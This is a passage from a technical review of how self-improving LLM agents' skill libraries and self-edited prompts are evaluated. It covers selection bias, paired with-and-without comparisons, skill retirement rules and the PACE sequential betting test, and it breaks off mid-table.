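Here the success record is 94.6%, while the benefit is 6.7 percentage points.

The agent's choice of when to use a skill distorts the record further. Suppose half of the tasks are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 50% success rate, so the average is still 70%. If the agent retrieves a useless skill only for easy tasks, the skill will succeed in all of its first three uses 73% of the time, as often as the good skill in the example above.

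*What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026), a review of such evaluations, reports a similar result from *Skill Following* (2026). The agent succeeded more often on tasks for which it retrieved a skill than on other tasks. But it did even better on those same tasks without the skill library. The agent had retrieved skills for the easier tasks, and the skills seem to have made it slightly worse at them.

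A useless skill can also get credit for successes that another skill caused. Voyager retrieves the five most relevant skills for each new task. If one of them raises the success rate to 90% and the other four contribute nothing, all five end up with the same 90% record.

A skill that the agent never retrieves keeps its original record because it has no new successes or failures. If the agent prefers skills with good records, it may never retry a good skill that was unlucky at the start. *SkillBrew* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) scores a library partly by the share of its skills that the agent has retrieved at least once. This discourages keeping skills that the agent never retrieves, but it doesn't show whether those skills would have worked.

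### Running the same tasks with and without the skill

The remedy is to run the same tasks with and without the skill, keeping everything else fixed. To avoid adaptive dependence, these should be tasks that were not used to write the skill.

Detecting a rise from 70% to 90% takes about 62 runs in each arm, for a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power:

n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.1))² / 0.2² ≈ 62

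The first square root is the spread if both arms have an 80% success rate, and the second is the spread if the rates are 70% and 90%. The total of 124 runs is about 40 times as many as waiting for three successes would take. Detecting a rise from 70% to 75% would take about 1,250 runs per arm.

The extra runs produce a much better library. Of the 1,000 skills in the example, the comparison would accept about 80 of the 100 good ones and 22 of the 900 useless ones. About 22% of the kept skills would still be useless, because good skills are rare and 2.5% of useless ones show a significant gain by chance.

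Running the same tasks with and without the skill can reduce the number of runs needed if the tasks differ in difficulty. In the extreme case, each task's outcome is fixed under each condition, and the skill turns failure into success on one task in five and never does the reverse. About 38 tasks, or 76 runs, would then be enough. If each task instead has a 70% chance of success on any run, matching the tasks saves no runs. Sequential statistical tests, which can stop early, may also reduce the number of runs.

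An agent serving real customers can't usually answer the same request twice. It could instead withhold the skill from a random half of the requests, which gives a fair comparison but loses the benefit of comparing results on the same task.

*Skill or Skip?* (2026) reports that, across 513 pairs of runs, access to skills improved the outcome in 13.5%, harmed it in 8.4% and had no clear effect in the rest. Chance alone can produce both improvements and harms, so the 8.4% can't be read as the share of tasks that skills make worse. If a task succeeds 70% of the time with or without a skill, two independent runs will show a "harm" 21% of the time and an "improvement" equally often. Only the difference between the reported improvement and harm rates, about 5 percentage points, estimates the average effect.

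Zhang makes this point too, and adds that the comparison should include every task, not only those for which the agent retrieved a skill, because retrieval can depend on how the run was going. Skills also use tokens, so a fair comparison may need to give the agent without skills the same budget. In one study that Zhang cites, a web agent's gains could disappear when an agent without skills was allowed more steps at a similar cost.

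Comparisons in current research are often small. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) compares runs with and without skills while keeping the task, model and harness the same. It uses four tasks with three repeats each, or 12 runs for each combination of settings. Four tasks are a narrow basis for conclusions about other tasks.

### Credit for one skill among many

Comparing an agent with and without a set of skills doesn't show which skills helped. *Evolving to Match Capabilities* (2026) ran 607 tasks with and without human-written skills and found a small average gain for every model. When a task came with several skills, the study had to treat them as one bundle because the benchmarks don't allow estimates of a single skill's contribution.

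Hu and colleagues replay tasks with one retrieved skill removed. A model uses the results to decide whether to keep, rewrite or remove the skill. The system then tests several edited libraries on separate tasks and can leave the original unchanged. This improves on counting successes, but the replays are noisy. Suppose the agent has used a skill on ten tasks, each with a 70% chance of success, and replays each one once. If the skill has no effect, its measured benefit has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, as large as the benefit of a good skill in the earlier example.

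Testing skills by removing one at a time can also give the wrong answer when skills overlap. If two skills contain the same good advice, removing only one changes nothing, so each looks useless. An agent that then deletes both loses the advice.

Removing one step from a skill to see what it contributes can give a misleading result. If step 4 of a workflow depends on step 2, removing step 2 breaks the whole workflow, and *What Is a Skill Worth?* (2026) points out that the result then measures the breakage rather than step 2's contribution. The paper builds on the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages a part's contribution over many combinations of the other parts. It tests only combinations that still make a usable skill, but each one needs its own runs, so the method takes many runs.

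Asking a model to judge the skills takes fewer resources. *MASkills* (2026), a paper on teams of agents, has a model read a finished run and estimate how each skill affected the result compared with not using it. The estimate isn't based on an experiment, so it has the same weakness as the "helpful" marks in a playbook.

*CausalEvo* (2026) demonstrates a useful check for any scheme that assigns credit to rules: shuffle the credits among the rules and see whether the agent gets worse. On 24 health cases, the agent answered 17 correctly with the real credits, 15 with shuffled credits and 15 with no skill at all. The 95% interval for the gain over shuffled credits runs from −4 to 25 percentage points, so the test was too small to show whether the real credits helped.

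### When a useless skill is harmless

An agent's developers might reply that keeping a useless skill does little harm, while a strict test would reject some good skills. This reply is fairly strong in the three-successes example. If the agent uses all kept skills equally often, one at a time, keeping everything that passes would raise the average success rate unless each of the nine in ten skills that don't help lowered the success rate by more than about 6 points when used. At that level, slightly more than three harmful skills would pass for every good one, and their combined losses would cancel its 20-point gain.

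Guo and colleagues' results partly support the reply. They used their paired runs to teach a simple program when to load a skill. On 160 new tasks, it loaded skills 26% of the time and the agent solved 91.3%, compared with 81.9% when it never loaded any. A version that learned only from successes loaded skills 99.4% of the time, and the agent also solved 91.3%. The misleading record therefore did not lower the success rate, but loading skills almost every time used about 1,800 tokens per task instead of 1,200.

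In another experiment, Guo and colleagues gave the agent a skill that looked relevant but was the wrong one for the task. On 169 of 199 tasks, the only effect was a higher cost. The skill turned a right answer into a wrong one on 12 tasks, but only 6 of these failures persisted in repeat runs. Overall success fell from 81.4% to 78.4%, which could be chance.

A badly matched skill can do more damage when the tasks are hard. *EconSkills* (2026) tested web agents on live economic data. On tasks that closely matched a skill in the library, giving the agent five retrieved skills raised success from 44% to 48%. On tasks without a close match, offering the agent one skill it could ignore lowered success from 16.7% to 11.4%. The p-value was 0.043 and the study made several comparisons, so the evidence for harm is weak. If the 5.3-point drop is real, it is close to the 6-point limit in the example.

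A useless skill is mostly harmless if the agent can recognise when it doesn't apply, the extra tokens are cheap, and it doesn't displace a better skill. The last condition often fails because agents retrieve only a few skills at a time. By default, ReasoningBank retrieves only the lessons from the single most similar past task, so a useless lesson can easily displace a good one. A skill that takes actions, such as issuing refunds, needs a stricter test than advice does, because its mistakes may be hard to undo.

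## Libraries of self-written skills tested on new tasks

A library with many useless skills can still make an agent better overall. To find out, researchers need to test the agent on tasks that weren't used to build the library. In such tests, several well-known methods have improved agents little or not at all, while a few newer ones have improved them a lot.

### Skills written without practice

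The most quoted result comes from *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks from fields such as finance, cybersecurity and office work. Each task came with skills that human contributors had written or collected, and each combination ran the tasks three times with the skills and three times without. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved.

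Three of the combinations were also tested with self-written skills. The agent first wrote a set of skills for the task, then tried to solve it using only those. Pass rates were 8.1, 11.3 and 11.5 points lower than with no skills. Many papers cite older figures from the same benchmark, a gain of 16.2 points for human-curated skills and 0.0 for model-written ones. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports a loss of 1.3 points for model-written skills. The tasks have changed between versions, as *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) points out, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but none shows a benefit from model-written skills.

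This is weak evidence about learning from experience, because the agent wrote its skills before attempting the task and had no lucky results to choose from. Li and colleagues traced the loss to skills the agent never opened, effort that went into writing skills instead of solving the task, and wrong advice. The 16.6 points also come from a favourable set of tasks, because the benchmark's reviewers rejected tasks where skills made no measurable difference.

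### Learning tasks and new tasks

*SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests skills written from an agent's own experience. Its 180 tasks form 30 families of six, and the tasks in a family share an underlying procedure. The agent first works through three learning tasks. After an attempt, a separate model call reads a summary of the run and the checker's feedback, and may write or revise a skill. Lei and colleagues then freeze the library and test it on the other three tasks. One hides the need for the skill in a broader request, one offers a tempting shortcut, and one requires several skills together. They also rerun the learning tasks with the finished library.

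The table gives success rates for four Claude models in Anthropic's Claude Code harness. Here each library started from incomplete human-written skills, and the model revised them after every learning task.

| Model | Learning tasks, no skills | Learning tasks replayed with the library | New tasks, no skills | New tasks with the library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 38.9% | 46.7% | 37.8% | 37.8% |
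| Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 44.4% | 32.2% | 36.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 37.8% | 44.4% | 38.9% | 38.9% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 41.1% | 38.9% | 35.6% | 33.3% |

The average gain is 3.6 points on the replayed tasks and 0.6 on the new ones. Each rate covers 90 tasks and has a standard error of about 5 points, so these rows alone are weak evidence. But Lei and colleagues report the same pattern across ten model configurations. Libraries often helped on the tasks they came from, while the gains on new tasks were unstable. A skill can raise the replay score by storing details of a task the agent has already seen, like the instruction about blue kettles.

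Lei and colleagues also gave agents the raw records of their earlier runs instead of the skills written from them. Agents often did better with the raw records, so the records contained useful information that the model lost when it wrote the skills.

### The order of the tasks

Agents using Agent Workflow Memory or ReasoningBank learn while working through a series of tasks, so each task is new when they reach it. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) reran both methods with GPT-5-mini, three times per setting. The model that writes the lessons was told whether each task had actually succeeded, which avoids the errors a model can make when judging success.

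On the 812 web-browsing tasks of the WebArena benchmark, the agent without memory solved 54.8%. In the usual task order, it solved 54.1% with Agent Workflow Memory and 56.3% with ReasoningBank, though chance could explain ReasoningBank's 1.5-point gain (p = 0.23). The usual order runs roughly from easy tasks to hard ones. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, the agent with ReasoningBank scored 4.5 points lower than the agent without memory. They tried only two shuffled orders, and ReasoningBank was less sensitive to the order on a second benchmark.

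The original studies reported clear gains from both methods, but with weaker agents. ReasoningBank raised an older agent's success rate from 46.7% to 53.9% on a subset of WebArena. The newer agent solved 55.3% of that subset without memory.

Results also varied more from run to run with memory than without it in 17 of 24 comparisons. Three runs give only a very rough estimate of spread, but a plausible reason for the increase is that an early accident can enter the memory and affect everything afterwards. On some map tasks, the route planner failed to load, so the agent estimated the distance with a formula for points on a sphere. This occasionally gave the right answer, and the agent stored the trick as a lesson. The earlier it did so, the more often it retrieved the lesson later.

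Other bad lessons were not due to luck. The agent often advised itself to use a programming interface, although it could only use a browser. Ye and colleagues then gave the model that wrote the lessons the grading criteria, the browser's error messages and clearer instructions about the environment. In one shuffled order, this raised the score from 49.8% to 52.7%, still below the score of the agent without memory.

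### Library drift and the retirement of skills

An agent needs a way to remove bad lessons if they spread. *Library Drift* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) defines its title term as a decline in which an agent's growing skill library makes it perform worse than it would with no skills. The paper describes three stages. First, the agent adds skills without checking their results. Then similar skills crowd the library, and the agent retrieves the wrong ones. Finally, misleading skills cause failures that look just like those of an agent facing a hard task.

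Their system, which the team describes more fully in *Ratchet* (2026), controls the library in three ways:

- **Retirement by results.** A skill's score is its successes minus its failures, divided by its number of uses. The system retires a skill whose score is −0.10 or lower.
- **A minimum of evidence.** No skill can be retired this way before it has had 100 uses.
- **A cap.** At most 50 skills are active, and when the library is full, the lowest-scoring skill makes way for a new one.

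The system also has a fixed guide to writing skills. Zhang and colleagues tested it with Claude Opus 4.7 on 100 hard programming problems, 60 for learning and 40 for testing. The table shows how much the success rate on the 40 test problems rose between the first ten and the last ten of 100 rounds, averaged over three runs.

| Version | Gain, in points | Active skills at the end | Retired skills |
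|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 32.8 | 50 | 89 |
| Skills written but never used | 0.2 | 42 | 15 |
| No writing guide | 18.7 | 50 | 84 |
| Cap of 100 instead of 50 | 31.7 | 100 | 55 |
| Retirement after 20 uses, at a score of 0 or lower | −1.9 | 2 | 51 |

The full system's gain is far too large to be luck. The 40 problems weren't entirely held out, because the system restores an older library after five bad rounds in a row on them, but that could hardly produce a gain of this size. Averaging over ten rounds also avoids picking a lucky one. The best single round is a poorer measure, since even an agent that used no skills rose from 28.3% at the start to 37.5% in its best round. Zhang and colleagues report a rise from 65% to 87% on software repair tasks, but the 87% comes from the best of 20 rounds, so part of that gain is probably luck.

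The experiment provides less evidence about drift itself. Retirement was on in every version, so the results can't show whether the library would have decayed without it. Doubling the cap hardly changed the average gain, although the three runs differed more from one another. *Selm* (2026) describes another system that removes skills. Its accuracy stayed at 17.5% after five skills were added, then rose to 30.0% after the next round, in which two skills were added and four were voted down. Either change could have caused the rise.

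The retirement score also shares the main fault of a bare success record, since it ignores what would have happened without the skill. A score of −0.10 means a success rate of 45%. If the model solves 26% of the problems unaided, a skill that raises this to 40% helps a lot, but it has an 87% chance of failing the test after 100 uses. On easy problems, the same rule would keep a skill that lowers success from 90% to 60%.

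This fault may also explain why the strict version ended with only two skills, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the noise in 20 uses. The strict rule requires a success rate above 50%, and the helpful skill in the example would also fail it 87% of the time, but much sooner. Zhang and colleagues also prove that performance can't fall far below the level without skills. The proof assumes that the score measures a skill's true contribution, and even then it allows a fall of 35 points, so it gives no protection when the starting level is 26%.

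Comparing runs with and without the skill avoids this fault, but a difference of zero can mean either that the model no longer needs the skill or that it fails with or without it. *Beyond Gain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of 49 public software skills in which 39 brought no gain. The agent passed everything with or without the skill for 24 of these, and had the same imperfect pass rate both ways for the other 15.

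Wang and colleagues examined a published rule that retires a skill when its measured gain is within 10 points of zero. With one task per skill and one of their models, the rule retired 61% of the skills that the model no longer needed, but also 58% of those it still failed with. They propose retiring a skill only when the model scores at least 80% without it. When they checked the decisions on separate tasks, their rule retired 14% of the skills that the model still failed with, compared with 45% for the published rule. Retiring these skills does little harm to a single agent at first, because they weren't helping it. It matters more in a shared library, where another model might benefit from a skill or someone might repair it.

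Good evidence about a skill takes time to collect. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that trains a model together with its skill library. After 310 comparisons, one skill had a measured utility of 0.07, with a confidence interval above zero. When the system removed skills, it was usually because the library was full and only rarely because the evidence was against them.

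### Good libraries with doubtful skills

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coalition-Aware Skill Reliability for Self-Evolving Agents*, audited the skills of MemSkill, an agent that learns what to store from long conversations. They removed one skill at a time and asked the agent the same 314 questions. Only one of the eight skills in the library made a clear difference. It was "insert", which stores new facts and was worth 8.4 points. The newest skill had entered the library because the agent's score rose by 0.6 points, but its measured contribution in the audit was −0.5 points.

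Three of the eight skills had negative estimates, but the margin of error was about 4 points, so the audit doesn't show that any of them did harm. The promotion rule relied on differences much smaller than anyone could attribute to a single skill with a test of this size. A skill's value also depended on the other skills. When Zhao and colleagues removed a skill for recording relationships, the contribution of "insert" fell from 8.4 points to 1.8.

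The skills added late in training are a better test of harm. Over three runs, the usual rule accepted 6 of 12 new skills, each because the agent's score had gone up. Together, the accepted skills lowered performance on three benchmarks by an average of 1.4 points, but the three changes were −3.5, +2.5 and −3.1 points, so the evidence that the skills hurt overall is weak.

Zhao and colleagues propose a stricter rule, which removes random groups of skills and gives most weight to how much the agent's performance drops on average without them. It accepted only 1 of the 12. Agents using it scored 55.5% on two conversation benchmarks, compared with 54.1% under the usual rule.

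They also moved the libraries to HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. The contribution of "insert" changed from +8.4 points to −3.5 there, although the interval for the second figure includes zero. They then switched off skills that made the agent's stored notes a poorer match for the new questions, a test that doesn't use the correct answers. This removed "insert" from five of the six libraries, and all six improved, by 2 to 9 points. Whenever the method removed "insert", it removed at least one other skill too, so the improvement can't be credited to that removal alone. Still, the results are fairly good evidence that some skills from the old domain did harm in the new one.

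### When small amounts of luck add up

*Backtesting Strategies Based on Multiple Signals* (Novy-Marx, 2015) studied strategies that pick stocks by combining several signals, the closest thing in finance to a skill library. If two useless signals each have an insignificant t-statistic of 1.5 in a backtest, a portfolio that follows both earns their average return, but their ups and downs partly cancel. Its t-statistic is therefore about 1.5 × √2, or 2.1, which passes the usual threshold for significance. Five useless signals with t-statistics of 1 would reach about 2.2.

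Choosing the signals makes the bias much worse. Novy-Marx shows that combining the best k of n useless signals is almost as misleading as picking the single best of n^k, partly because there are so many possible portfolios. A trader can choose 3 signals out of 10 in 120 ways and bet for or against each one, which makes 120 × 8, or 960, portfolios, close to 10³. For the best 3 of 10, Novy-Marx found that a result needs a t-statistic of almost 4 to be significant, instead of about 2.

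Selection bias can also affect skills. Suppose the shop's agent handles ten types of email and has 40 test emails of each type. For each type, it writes four useless skills and keeps the one that scores highest on those emails. If the true success rate is 60%, the winner for each type will score about 68% on average. That is only one standard error above 60%, so no single skill looks remarkable. But the whole library also scores about 68% on all 400 emails, which is more than three standard errors above 60%.

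The agent tried only 40 skills, but it chose among 4¹⁰ (about a million) possible libraries, so correcting for 40 tries would not be enough. The best of 40 useless edits, each tested on all 400 emails, would score about 65% on average, and the useless library would easily score higher than that.

The analogy with trading signals holds when an agent uses the same tasks to choose its skills and to score the finished library. It is weaker for systems like ReasoningBank, which don't pick the top scorers. A trader can also turn a bad signal into a good one by doing the opposite, but an agent usually can't do this with a skill, so it has fewer combinations to choose from. The largest difference is on new data, where a portfolio built on useless signals should earn nothing on average before trading costs, while useless skills can displace good ones and make the agent perform worse than it would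 with no library.

Novy-Marx advises judging what each signal adds rather than trusting a combination because it backtests well. Doing this for skills can require many test questions. In the audit of MemSkill, Zhao and colleagues used 314 questions and could measure each contribution to within 4 points. They would have needed about 5,000 to measure it to within 1 point.

### Finding out why a library disappoints

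Selection luck can't be the main reason for the poor results on SkillsBench and SkillEvolBench, because the agents there didn't choose skills by their scores. Different comparisons can separate the possible causes:

| Possible cause | Comparison that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Selection luck | Promoted skills and randomly chosen candidates, both on new tasks |
| Wrong retrieval | The right skill supplied by hand, and the agent's own choice from the library |
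| Crowded context | A small and a large library, with the right skill supplied in both |
| Poor writing | The agent's skills, and either human-written skills or raw records of the same runs |
| Skills fitted to the learning tasks | Replayed learning tasks and new tasks of the same kind |

Both groups in the first comparison need the same number of skills. If the promoted skills do no better than the random ones, the promotion test mostly selected skills that had succeeded by luck.

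The best evidence so far concerns retrieval. *More Skills, Worse Agents?* (Song and Wei, 2026) started with 38 task-model pairs from SkillsBench in which a skill had been found to help, then placed the helpful skills in increasingly large libraries. When the library held 202 skills, the pass rate fell by 21 percentage points. In a task that required counting coins in a video, the agent chose a skill for extracting video frames instead of the right one in all 26 runs.

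Song and Wei split the 21 points into two parts. Choosing the wrong skill, or none, accounted for 14 points, with a 95% interval from 6 to 26. The other 7 points came from worse performance when the agent made the same choice as it did with the small library. A crowded context may explain this part, but the interval runs from −13 to 25, which includes zero. The share of runs in which the agent used only helpful skills fell from 88% to 53%, and the share in which it used no skill rose from 12% to 39%.

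Selection may have inflated the drop a little, because Song and Wei kept only pairs in which the skill had shown a gain of at least 4 points. But selection doesn't explain why the drop grew from 8 points with 52 skills to 21 points with 202, since both figures use the same starting point. *SkillBuffBench* could measure more widely how much performance is lost to retrieval, because it runs the same tasks with no skill, with a hand-picked skill, and with a library from which the agent chooses.

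Poorly written skills can get worse as a library ages. *SKILL-KD* (2026) examined the edit histories of skills and found that some rules, such as one for extracting numbers from documents, had gradually changed to fit the latest case. Other edits filled skills with incidental details or overwrote advice that had worked. *SkillEvoReg* (2026) tests directly for this kind of decline by running the agent through the SkillEvolBench learning tasks a second time, then checking the library on tasks the agent has never seen.

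### Skills that did transfer

EvoSkill is the main counter-example. Alzubi and colleagues tested its skills on questions that the search had not used. On OfficeQA, which asks about US Treasury documents, the agent answered 60.6% of questions correctly without the skills. Skills from three searches with different amounts of training data raised this to 63.4%, 65.8% and 64.5%, and a library that merged skills from separate runs reached 67.9%. On SealQA, where web searches return conflicting information, accuracy rose from 26.6% to 38.7%.

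One of the SealQA skills tells the agent to search thoroughly and check several sources before it answers. This skill was also tested, unchanged, on 128 questions from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. It raised accuracy from 43.5% to 48.8%, though some of that gain may come from the extra searching.

Each figure comes from a single run, and the tests were small. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is about 7 points for SealQA and 6 for BrowseComp. The BrowseComp gain alone could easily be chance. But every comparison showed a gain, and none of these questions was used to choose the skills.

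EvoSkill may have managed with only 17 evaluation questions on OfficeQA because most of its proposals were good. The model that wrote them could compare the agent's failed training answers with the correct ones, which may have helped. *EvoSkill v2* (2026) gives some support to this idea. With detailed feedback, its skills passed more held-out spreadsheet tasks than those of SkillOpt, a rival method. With only pass-or-fail feedback, the two methods were about equal on those tasks, though EvoSkill stayed ahead on a set of banking tasks.

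## Prompt edits kept whenever the score rises

A small evaluation set is a bigger risk for an agent whose proposals are worse than EvoSkill's. The promotion rule then matters a lot, and the usual rule is to keep any change that scores better. Shawn measured how often this rule goes wrong in agents that edit their own prompts, and proposed a test called PACE to replace it. PACE treats each comparison as a bet and can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

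### Runs with and without a real improvement

Shawn tested three small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, on school math problems. In each round, a separate language model proposed one edit to the agent's instructions, and the agent tried it on the same 40 problems. Shawn also scored each edit on 120 other problems that the promotion rule never used. A promotion counted as false if accuracy on those 120 problems did not rise.

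In some runs, Shawn planted a harmful instruction in the starting prompt. Removing it was a large, real improvement among edits that mostly did little. The other runs had no such improvement available. The models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.7, so scores varied even when the prompt stayed the same.

| Runs | Promotions per run, keep-if-better | Share false | Change in accuracy | Promotions per run, PACE | Change in accuracy |
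|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement planted, 1.5B model | 3.4 | 42% | +57 points | 1.0 | +57 points |
| Improvement planted, 3B model | 3.0 | 30% | +54 points | 1.0 | +74 points |
| No improvement, 0.5B model | 20.7 | 82% | −4.9 points | 0.3 | 0 |
| No improvement, 1.5B model | 15.3 | 72% | −3.1 points | 0.3 | −1 point |
| No improvement, 3B model | 13.3 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The evidence that keep-if-better makes many false promotions is much stronger than the evidence that those promotions do damage. With the planted improvement, the 1.5B model ended equally accurate under both rules, and the 3B model did worse under keep-if-better, but its five runs varied so much that chance could explain the difference. The 0.5B model's loss of 4.9 points is an average over only three runs and has a p-value of about 0.1. The 3B model lost nothing even though all its promotions were false, which is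 possible because an edit with no effect also counts as false.

The labels are uncertain too. If an edit changes the outcome on a tenth of the problems, its measured effect on 120 problems has a standard error of about 2.9 points. An edit that truly adds 2 points would then be labelled false more than a quarter of the time. Shawn also labelled the edits at temperature zero, so an edit that only made the sampled answers more reliable might have shown no effect. Still, mislabelling can't be the main explanation in the runs without a planted improvement, since the 13 to 21 promotions in each run together produced no gain.

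Hu and Tang's loops promoted instructions far less often. With a 1.5B model, also on school mathematics, they made only about two promotions per run over 20 rounds. A likely reason is that Hu and Tang scored each instruction once on each problem and reused the result, so a lucky incumbent kept its inflated score. The incumbent loses this advantage in a loop that samples new answers every round.

### A bet on each decisive problem

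PACE tests one candidate as follows:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Run the candidate and the incumbent on the same problem.
3. If both succeed or both fail, ignore the problem and go on to the next.
4. Otherwise, bet half the current wealth on the candidate. A win for the candidate multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and a loss multiplies it by 0.5.
5. Promote the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable risk of a false promotion. With α = 0.05, the target is 20.
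6. If the problems run out first, keep the incumbent.

Comparing the versions problem by problem gives more information than comparing their totals. Suppose a new instruction raises the number of emails the shop's agent resolves from 24 to 27. The new version may have resolved three emails that the old one failed on and lost none, which would leave a wealth of 3.4, or it may have gained twelve and lost nine, which would leave 0.25. The score rises by three either way, but the second result is much weaker evidence of an improvement.

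A candidate that wins every decisive problem raises the wealth from 1 to 1.5, then to 2.25, and so on, reaching 17.1 after seven wins and 25.6 after eight, when PACE promotes it. A single loss raises the number of wins needed to ten, because nine wins and one loss give only 19.2. The candidate from the earlier sign-test example, with nine wins and three losses, would reach 4.8.

The wealth measures the strength of the evidence. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) proposes reporting it instead of p-values, and suggests that multiplying the money by 5 might merit attention, while multiplying it by 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive.

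### Why the agent can look as often as it likes

An ordinary p-value is valid only if the agent runs the test once, after a number of results fixed in advance. Suppose the agent instead repeats the sign test after every decisive problem and promotes the candidate the first time p falls below 0.05. A useless candidate then has a 6.3% chance of promotion within twelve decisive problems, and the chance approaches 100% if the agent keeps testing.

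The betting test avoids this. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, it has at most a 50% chance of winning each decisive problem. At exactly 50%, a wealth of w becomes 1.5w or 0.5w with equal probability, which averages w. The average wealth therefore never rises above its starting value of 1, however many bets the agent makes and however it decides when to stop.

Now let q be the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20, and imagine a bettor who stops at that moment. In a fraction q of cases, the bettor leaves with at least 20. In all other cases the bettor has at least 0, because nobody can lose more than the current wealth. The average is therefore at least 20q. But it can't be more than 1, so q is at most 1/20, or 5%. In general,

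P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939. If the candidate is worse than the incumbent, the bets are unfavourable and the bound still holds.

Statisticians call a running score of this kind an e-process. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains that it stays valid no matter when or why the tester stops. A tester who sees promising early results can therefore add more problems, which would invalidate an ordinary p-value.

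With bets of one half and unlimited problems, the true chance of promoting a candidate that is exactly as good as the incumbent is between 3.3% and 5%. The chance is much lower on a short test, about 0.8% if only 12 of 40 problems are decisive.

### Small gains rarely pass

The wealth can reach 20 only if the candidate is at least eight problems ahead at some point, a fifth of a 40-problem set. The next table shows what this means for an edit that fixes some failures and causes no new ones. The last column is for a sign test run once, after all 40 problems.

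| True gain | Chance that PACE promotes the edit | Chance with a single sign test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | below 0.1% | 5% |
| 10 points | 4% | 37% |
| 20 points | 56% | 92% |
| 30 points | 94% | over 99% |

On a small, fixed set of problems, the sign test is clearly better at finding real gains if the agent checks the results only once. PACE is more useful when each run is expensive and the agent can get more problems if it needs them.

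Shawn's planted improvement raised the score by more than 50 points, so almost any sensible test would have found it. A paired test of fixed size also made exactly one promotion per run and no false ones. Most of PACE's advantage over keep-if-better therefore came from requiring strong evidence. The betting mainly saved effort, and with the 1.5B model, PACE evaluated about 18% fewer problems than keep-if-better. Shawn also planted a milder instruction, and removing it raised the score by about 18 points. Keep-if-better gained all 18 points, but 17% of its promotions were false, while PACE gained 14 points with no false promotions.

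The size of the bet also matters. Betting half the wealth is ideal for a candidate that wins three quarters of the decisive problems. If the candidate wins fewer than 63%, the wealth tends to shrink toward zero as problems are added. Suppose an edit changes the outcome on 20% of problems and wins 60% of those, for a true gain of 4 points. PACE will usually reject it even with thousands of problems. If each bet were one fifth of the wealth, the wealth would typically reach 20 after about 150 decisive problems, or 750 problems in all.

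*Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (2021) notes that there is no obvious choice of bet when the alternative hypothesis is not fully specified. One solution is to base each bet on the earlier results, which keeps the guarantee because the bet is still set before the next result. Hu and Tang tried this in exploratory runs with their 1.5B model. With 16 tasks in the evaluation set, the test never promoted anything. With 64 tasks on question sorting, it made 3 promotions in three runs, compared with 13 for keep-if-better, and the average gains were similar at 16.0 and 17.8 points.

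### What the guarantee leaves out

The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so an agent that tests 200 useless edits can expect up to ten false promotions. *The Language of Betting* gives the example of a scientist who stakes $1 on each of 20 tests, loses the first 19 and wins $20 on the last. This only recovers the total stake, so the one success is not evidence. A guarantee for the whole run requires dividing a single error budget among all the edits, as *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) does.

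Even for a single candidate, the guarantee holds only if the test problems played no part in writing or choosing that candidate. If an agent picks the best of four edits on the evaluation set and then runs PACE on the same problems, any luck that helped the edit get picked also helps it pass the test. An edit like the one about blue kettles is certain to win before the betting starts. Shawn reused the same 40 problems throughout each run, so the low number of false promotions is an experimental result that the theorem does not fully explain.

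Hu and Tang tested PACE independently, one decision at a time on fresh tasks. With 16 tasks, keep-if-better lowered true performance by an average of 0.47 points per decision, while PACE, which promoted almost nothing, raised it by 0.02. With 128 tasks, keep-if-better added an average of 0.50 points per decision and PACE added 0.43, so PACE no longer had an advantage.

The larger, preplanned study also did not confirm that keep-if-better makes agents much worse. The loss was 5.4 points in the exploratory runs on bank queries, but only 0.6 points in the larger study. A stricter rule could do worse than keep-if-better. On question sorting with 16 tasks, loops that used a sign test at the 0.05 level ended 7.4 points below keep-if-better with the 1.5B model and 12.3 points below it with a 7B model. The first few rewrites were often real improvements, but the test rejected nearly all of them.

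The choice of rule should therefore depend on how much harm a bad edit can do. For an agent that starts from a one-sentence prompt and can easily undo its edits, keep-if-better may be good enough, as long as nobody relies on the score it reports. To correct that score, Hu and Tang suggest running the first and latest instructions on 64 tasks that the loop has never used, which takes only 128 evaluations. For loops with 16 tasks, this removed the average bias in the reported gain and reduced its typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points.

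### Larger models and popular optimizers

Shawn's models are tiny by current standards, but several studies have tested larger ones with GEPA, a widely used optimizer in which a language model reads failed attempts and rewrites the prompt. Hu and Tang ran it on bank queries, with a 4B model answering and a 27B model writing the edits. With 16 validation tasks, the prompt improved by 18.8 points on GEPA's own scores but only 1.2 points on held-out tasks. With 256 validation tasks, the gains were 2.9 and 1.2 points.

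Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, compared such gains with luck directly. They ran GEPA and SkillOpt, which edits a skill document and keeps an edit only if the score strictly rises. To simulate useless candidates, they took the winner's task-by-task gains over the starting version, subtracted the average, and flipped the signs at random. They then recorded the best of as many simulated candidates as the optimizer had tried, and repeated this 20,000 times. With the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, they found:

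| Optimizer and task | Candidates | Gain when selecting | Typical best of as many useless candidates | Gain on test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
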